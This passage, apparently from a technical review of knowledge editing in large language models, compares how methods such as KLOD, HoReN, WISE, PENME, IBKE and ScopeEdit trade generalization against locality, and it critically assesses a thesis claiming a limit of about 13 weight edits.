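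KLOD trains the model as LocFT-BF does, but adds a penalty for changing the probabilities of tokens other than the new answer. Jeong and colleagues tested it with up to 150,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. KLOD's locality fell from over 85% at 3,000 edits to about 60% at 150,000, while LocFT-BF's fell to about 30% and UltraEdit's to about 10%. Yang and colleagues had previously made 100,000 edits with LocFT-BF and found that the model kept its general ability, but they did not report locality. Both methods train on all the edits jointly, so neither result shows what happens when thousands of updates arrive one at a time.

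### Memory growth and outdated edits

A codebook avoids this kind of drift but keeps growing. On Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN stores a value of 4,096 numbers for each new entry, or about 4.1 million per 1,000 edits. WISE adds 58.7 million at the start and nothing afterwards. Fang and colleagues calculate that HoReN's memory becomes larger than WISE's at 14,000 to 15,000 edits. But their figure for HoReN leaves out its keys, which they say would roughly double the total, while their figure for WISE includes its routing memory. With the keys included, HoReN's memory passes WISE's at about 7,000 edits, and at 50,000 it would hold around 400 million numbers, or 5% of the model's size.

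The search also takes time. With 1,000 edits, a query took about 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE and 30 with WISE or AlphaEdit.

Deleting outdated entries would slow this growth, and it may be necessary for correct answers. Suppose a memory already contains the Burnham edit when someone else becomes prime minister. HoReN keeps both the old entry and the new one, and it matches a reworded question to whichever key is more similar, which may be the old one. If both edits used the same prompt, their keys are identical, and the published matching rule gives no basis for choosing the newer entry. Fang and colleagues list such conflicts over time as future work. For now, an operator would have to find and remove the old entry.

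Weight edits aren't stored as separate entries that an operator can delete. An operator could save each ROME update and subtract it later, but later edits were calculated with that update in place, so removing it would shift their outputs too. With LocFT-BF, the operator can drop the outdated edit from the training set and fine-tune the original model again. At the measured 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit on Llama 3 8B, redoing 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes.

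## Whether an edit can be both general and local

Many of the editors described so far apply an edit to more rewordings only by also changing more of the outputs they should leave alone. This supports the claim that, for a given method, moving the threshold improves either generality or locality and worsens the other. It is much harder to show that every method must have this tradeoff.

### Moving a threshold

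Suppose a gate compares inputs with one stored key. Three paraphrases of the edit prompt lie at distances 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1 from the key, and three hard negatives at 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0. The result depends on the radius:

| Radius | Paraphrases caught | Misfires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Widening the radius can add inputs but never removes any, so the gate misses no more paraphrases than before and misfires at least as often. The same is true of any gate that compares a score with a single threshold, including SERAC's classifier.

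A better representation changes the distances themselves. If a retrained encoder put the paraphrases at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and the negatives at 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1, a radius of 1.2 would include all the paraphrases and exclude all the negatives. The radius would still control a trade-off between generality and locality, but the operator would not have to sacrifice either.

Rizwan and colleagues tested PENME, the gate with a learned projection, by raising $\tau$, the allowance in each edit's threshold, in 20 steps from 0.01 to 0.2. At the low end, locality was nearly perfect but generalization was poor. As $\tau$ rose, generalization improved and locality gradually declined. Each model had a setting that balanced the two.

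How well an edit can balance generality and locality depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B, the average distance from an edit was 0.25 for its test paraphrases and 1.38 for irrelevant prompts. On T5-small, the averages were 0.49 and 0.53, which leaves far less room for a threshold. Even on Llama-2-7B, the farthest paraphrase was at 1.59 and the nearest irrelevant prompt at 0.62, so no single radius would have sorted every prompt correctly.

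Rizwan and colleagues also changed the representation by retraining the projection on GPT-2 XL with different margins, the distance to which training pushes irrelevant prompts away. They adjusted $\tau$ each time to balance the two scores:

| Margin | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Between margins of 10 and 40, both measures rose together, which moving a threshold alone can't achieve.

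### A proof that weight edits cannot be perfect

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis completed in May at the University of Hong Kong, argues that perfect generalization and perfect locality are incompatible. The theorem has five premises:

1. A matrix $W$ stores $n$ facts as keys $w_i$ and values $v_i$, with $W w_i = v_i$ for each.
2. There are more facts than dimensions. If keys have $d$ entries, the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is greater than 1. Guo puts it at about 2.1 for Llama-2-7B, or some 8,600 facts in 4,096 dimensions.
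3. The keys have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost at right angles. The dot product of any two is at most $c/\sqrt{d}$ in size, with $c \approx 1.10$. For Llama-2-7B this is about 0.017.
4. An edit adds a fixed change $\Delta W$ to the matrix, which then processes every input.
5. Perfect generalization means that the edited key gets exactly the new value, so $\Delta W w_i = v_i' - v_i$. Perfect locality means that $\Delta W w_j = 0$ for every other key.

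With so many keys in so few dimensions, the edited key is normally a combination of the others, $w_i = \sum_j a_j w_j$. If the edit leaves all the others unchanged, then

$$\Delta W w_i = \sum_j a_j\, \Delta W w_j = 0$$

and the edited fact doesn't change either. For example, suppose the keys are (1, 0) for the United Kingdom, (0.6, 0.8) for France and (0, 1) for Canada. The British key equals the French key minus 0.8 times the Canadian one, all divided by 0.6. Any matrix change that preserves the outputs for France and Canada therefore preserves the output for Britain.

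Guo goes on to estimate the damage. The average disturbance to another fact is at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\lVert v_i' - v_i \rVert$$

which for Llama-2-7B is 0.9% of the size of the edit. If each edit has size $\eta$ and the model tolerates a total disturbance of $\tau$ (unrelated to PENME's), the number of edits it can take is

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

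With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.87$, this gives 12.8, or about 13 edits. Guo recommends retraining the model instead of editing it beyond that point.

### How far to trust the estimate of 13

The proof that perfection is impossible is sound if its premises hold, but the estimate of 13 edits has much weaker support. Near-orthogonality limits how much keys can overlap, but the bound requires a minimum overlap. Guo fills this gap by treating the keys as random. For random keys, a least-squares calculation gives a disturbance of similar size, so 0.9% per edit is plausible.

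The larger problem is that the formula for $K^*$ adds the disturbances as if they all pointed in the same direction, although the proof treats the edits as independent. Independent changes partly cancel, so with the same inputs the total disturbance would reach the tolerance after about 160 edits instead of 13.

The dimension is also doubtful. Guo uses 4,096, the length of Llama-2-7B's hidden state, but ROME edits the second MLP matrix, whose keys have 11,008 entries in this model. If that matrix held only 8,600 facts, $\alpha$ would be below 1 and the theorem wouldn't apply. The matrix may well hold more facts, but nobody has counted them.

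Guo tested the prediction by editing Llama-2-7B and checking how many of 5,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model retained:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

Retention declines steadily, with no sudden drop near 13 edits. By these figures, it falls below 90% soon after 10 edits for ROME and soon after 15 for MEMIT. The thesis's text puts these points at 15 and 25 edits, and its formula predicts 38 for MEMIT, which edited three layers. Guo also chose the tolerance of 0.1 to match the point where TriviaQA answers noticeably worsen, which accounts for some of the formula's agreement with the ROME results. Tolerances from 0.05 to 0.15 give predictions from 6 to 19 edits.

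Published runs go far beyond 13 edits. AlphaEdit's locality on zsRE was still 0.74 after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, and KLOD's was about 60% after 150,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Both methods had lost some locality, so these results don't contradict the theorem. Guo's formula also allows both methods more edits than ROME, because their changes have higher rank. In Guo's tests, the limit rose from 13 edits at rank one to 89 at rank ten. But the results show that 13 edits is not a general limit on useful weight editing. Guo describes the figure as a design guideline that individual sequences of edits may exceed without harm.

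### What the theorem leaves open

The argument assumes that one fixed change processes every input, which isn't true of gated editors. When GRACE or HoReN finds no match, the original layer produces its original output, so locality is exact for that input. Near-orthogonal keys also make gating easier. A similarity of 0.017 between two facts lets a weight edit to one slightly affect the other, but it is far below HoReN's matching threshold of 0.80 or more. The argument could still apply inside WISE's edited copy, where many edits share one matrix.

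The theorem also provides little information about paraphrases, because its "generalization" requires only that one key retrieve the new value, which is closer to reliability. Real paraphrases produce somewhat different keys, and it is hard to include them while excluding questions that look similar. Some disturbances also do not matter to a user, since a small change in a hidden vector often does not change the answer. Guo lists nonlinear interactions between features as an open problem.

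Even among weight edits without a gate, some methods do much better than others on both measures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained a network called IBKE to turn an edit's gradient into a weight change, as MEND does. IBKE first compresses the edit into a short internal representation, which is meant to keep what generalizes and drop the rest. On Qwen3-8B, the results were:

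| Editor and dataset | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, UniEdit | 64.2% | 99.1% |
| IBKE with extra examples, UniEdit | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| IBKE, CounterFact | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| IBKE with extra examples, CounterFact | 84.3% | 93.8% |

UniEdit is a large set of edits from 25 fields, including multi-step questions, and IBKE was trained on its training portion. Adding 512 examples each from CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE raised both scores on CounterFact, so the lower scores reflected a lack of suitable training data more than a necessary trade-off. Both scores are lenient because they count a token as correct if it is among the model's five most probable.

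### KLOD: stopping once the answer is likely enough

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when the model already prefers it, and it does not limit how the probabilities of all other words change. KLOD, published in August 2026, changes both of these behaviors.

For each token of the new answer, let $p$ be its current probability and $t$ a target that the developer sets. The editing loss is

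$$\max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With $t = 0.85$, the loss is 1.73 when $p$ is 0.5 and zero once $p$ reaches 0.85. A second term preserves the relative probabilities of all other tokens at that position. Suppose an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The original model gives "French" a probability of 0.90, "English" 0.01 and all other tokens 0.09. If "English" rises to 0.85, the term favors dividing the remaining 0.15 in the old proportions, with about 0.136 for "French" and 0.014 for the rest. A third term keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the original ones.

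Jeong and colleagues report these scores for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits:

| Method | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 55.83% | 1.87% |
| OVERTONE | 58.12% | 1.83% |
| KLOD, $t = 0.85$ | 47.37% | 44.75% |
| KLOD, $t = 1.0$ | 62.35% | 19.48% |
| KLOD, $t = 0.85$, without the second term | 52.70% | 9.15% |

At its main setting, KLOD scores 43 points higher than LocFT-BF on locality and 8 points lower on generalization. The lower generalization persisted when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. Raising $t$ to 1.0 improves generalization but loses some of the locality gain, and KLOD then beats both older methods on both measures. On Qwen2.5-7B it did so at the main setting too, with 68.10% generalization and 29.45% locality, compared with 55.20% and 8.13% for LocFT-BF.

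The target $t$ therefore works like a gate's radius, while the preservation terms improve the range of achievable results. Most of the locality on CounterFact comes from the second term. Excluding the new answer from that term also matters, because a penalty on the whole distribution would also penalize the edit. In a test without the third term, including the new answer lowered locality from 41.30% to 32.90%.

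KLOD is still far from local. Its locality score on CounterFact was 44.75%, meaning that more than half of the edited model's predictions on neighboring subjects changed. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that KLOD reduces the loss of locality but doesn't eliminate it.

### Setting the reach of each edit

Some edits have more consequences, or closer neighbors, than others, and a single threshold for all edits doesn't account for these differences. *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for models that process images as well as text. For each edit, it generates positive examples, whose outputs should change, and negative examples, whose outputs shouldn't, then uses both to set how far that edit reaches in a codebook. The model's weights don't change.

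In the threshold example, an edit with positives at 1.0 and 1.4 and its nearest negative at 1.8 could have a radius of 1.6. PENME's rule uses only the paraphrases and the allowance, so its radius could include a nearby negative. But an individual radius can't separate positives from negatives if a negative lies at 1.2, closer than one of the positives. The generated examples also have to resemble the questions users will ask.

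Weight edits to such models have the same problem. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined edits that had succeeded on the original request, all made with an existing method, M-ORE. Only 62.2% had the right scope. Another 28.6% failed to carry over to other wordings or images, 7.2% affected unrelated inputs, and 2.0% had both problems.

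Their method, ScopeEdit, divides each weight change into two parts. It always writes a local part, which stores the correction. It scales a shared part, meant to carry the edit over to other wordings and images, by how well the text and image of the edit agree:

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\beta(\cos - \tau)\big) \times \frac{\text{length of the shorter vector}}{\text{length of the longer vector}}$$

$\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\beta$ sets how sharply the result changes around it, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the similarity equals the threshold and one vector is twice as long as the other, $\gamma$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and ScopeEdit writes the shared part at a quarter of its normal strength. The paper calls $\gamma$ a gate, but it acts only when ScopeEdit makes the edit. The method is still a weight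 edit because it doesn't check later questions.

After 100 edits to the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5, ScopeEdit scored 86.4% on altered images in a captioning task, compared with 78.3% for M-ORE. ScopeEdit also had higher locality on image questions, at 92.3% compared with 89.2% for M-ORE. LiveEdit, which routes each input to separately stored edits, had even higher locality (96.8%) but scored only 65.5% on altered images. The paper's locality formula compares the model with its state just before the latest edit, so it may miss gradual drift over a long sequence of edits.

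### Near-perfect scores on harder negatives

HoReN comes closest to showing that an editor can be both general and local, scoring 0.93 on generalization and 0.99 on locality after 1,000 zsRE edits. On WikiBigEdit, which has harder negatives, Fang and colleagues measured generalization of 0.75 to 0.77 and locality of 0.63 to 0.68.

This drop probably occurred because paraphrases and negatives overlap more in HoReN's representation of these prompts. Accumulated edits can't explain most of it, since locality was already down to 0.68 after 500 edits. A poorly chosen threshold can't fully explain it either, because a threshold that is too loose would lower locality but help generalization, and here both fell. Fang and colleagues suggest building keys from several tokens or layers, and adapting the threshold to each question.

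The result shows that near-perfect zsRE scores are not evidence of precise scope. Gates may still be better than weight edits, since HoReN did better than AlphaEdit on all three measures, and another representation might separate these prompts.

### When to prefer misses to misfires

As long as the two kinds of input overlap, an operator has to choose which error to accept. Widening a gate is worthwhile if

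$$\text{extra edits caught} \times \text{cost of a miss} > \text{extra misfires} \times \text{cost of a misfire}$$

In the threshold example, increasing the radius from 1.1 to 2.2 covers two more paraphrases but causes two misfires. If all six prompts are equally common, the larger radius is better only if a miss is worse than a misfire.

In practice, questions that concern an edit are rarer than questions that don't. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns any stored edit, and a gate catches 93% of those questions but misfires on 1% of the others. In 100,000 questions, it applies an edit correctly 93 times and wrongly 999 times. The real misfire rate could be much lower than 1%, because unrelated questions in ordinary use are mostly easier to exclude than benchmark negatives. An operator would need to measure the rate on actual traffic to know whether a locality score of 0.99 is good enough.

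For routine updates, a miss is usually better than a misfire. When the Burnham edit misses, the user gets the same outdated answer as before the edit, whereas a misfire makes the model name Burnham as the prime minister of Canada, which is a new error. Rizwan and colleagues likewise suggest a tight threshold when an operator can't accept any damage to the original model.

The preference reverses when the old answer is harmful and misapplying the new one is harmless. If an edit makes a model refuse to give out a private person's address, a miss exposes that person, while a misfire withholds some other address. Corrections to medical doses are harder, because applying the new dose to the wrong drug could be as dangerous as keeping the old one. For those, an operator could use a wide gate to find possible matches and a second step to check whether the edit applies, as EREN does with its stored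 notes.
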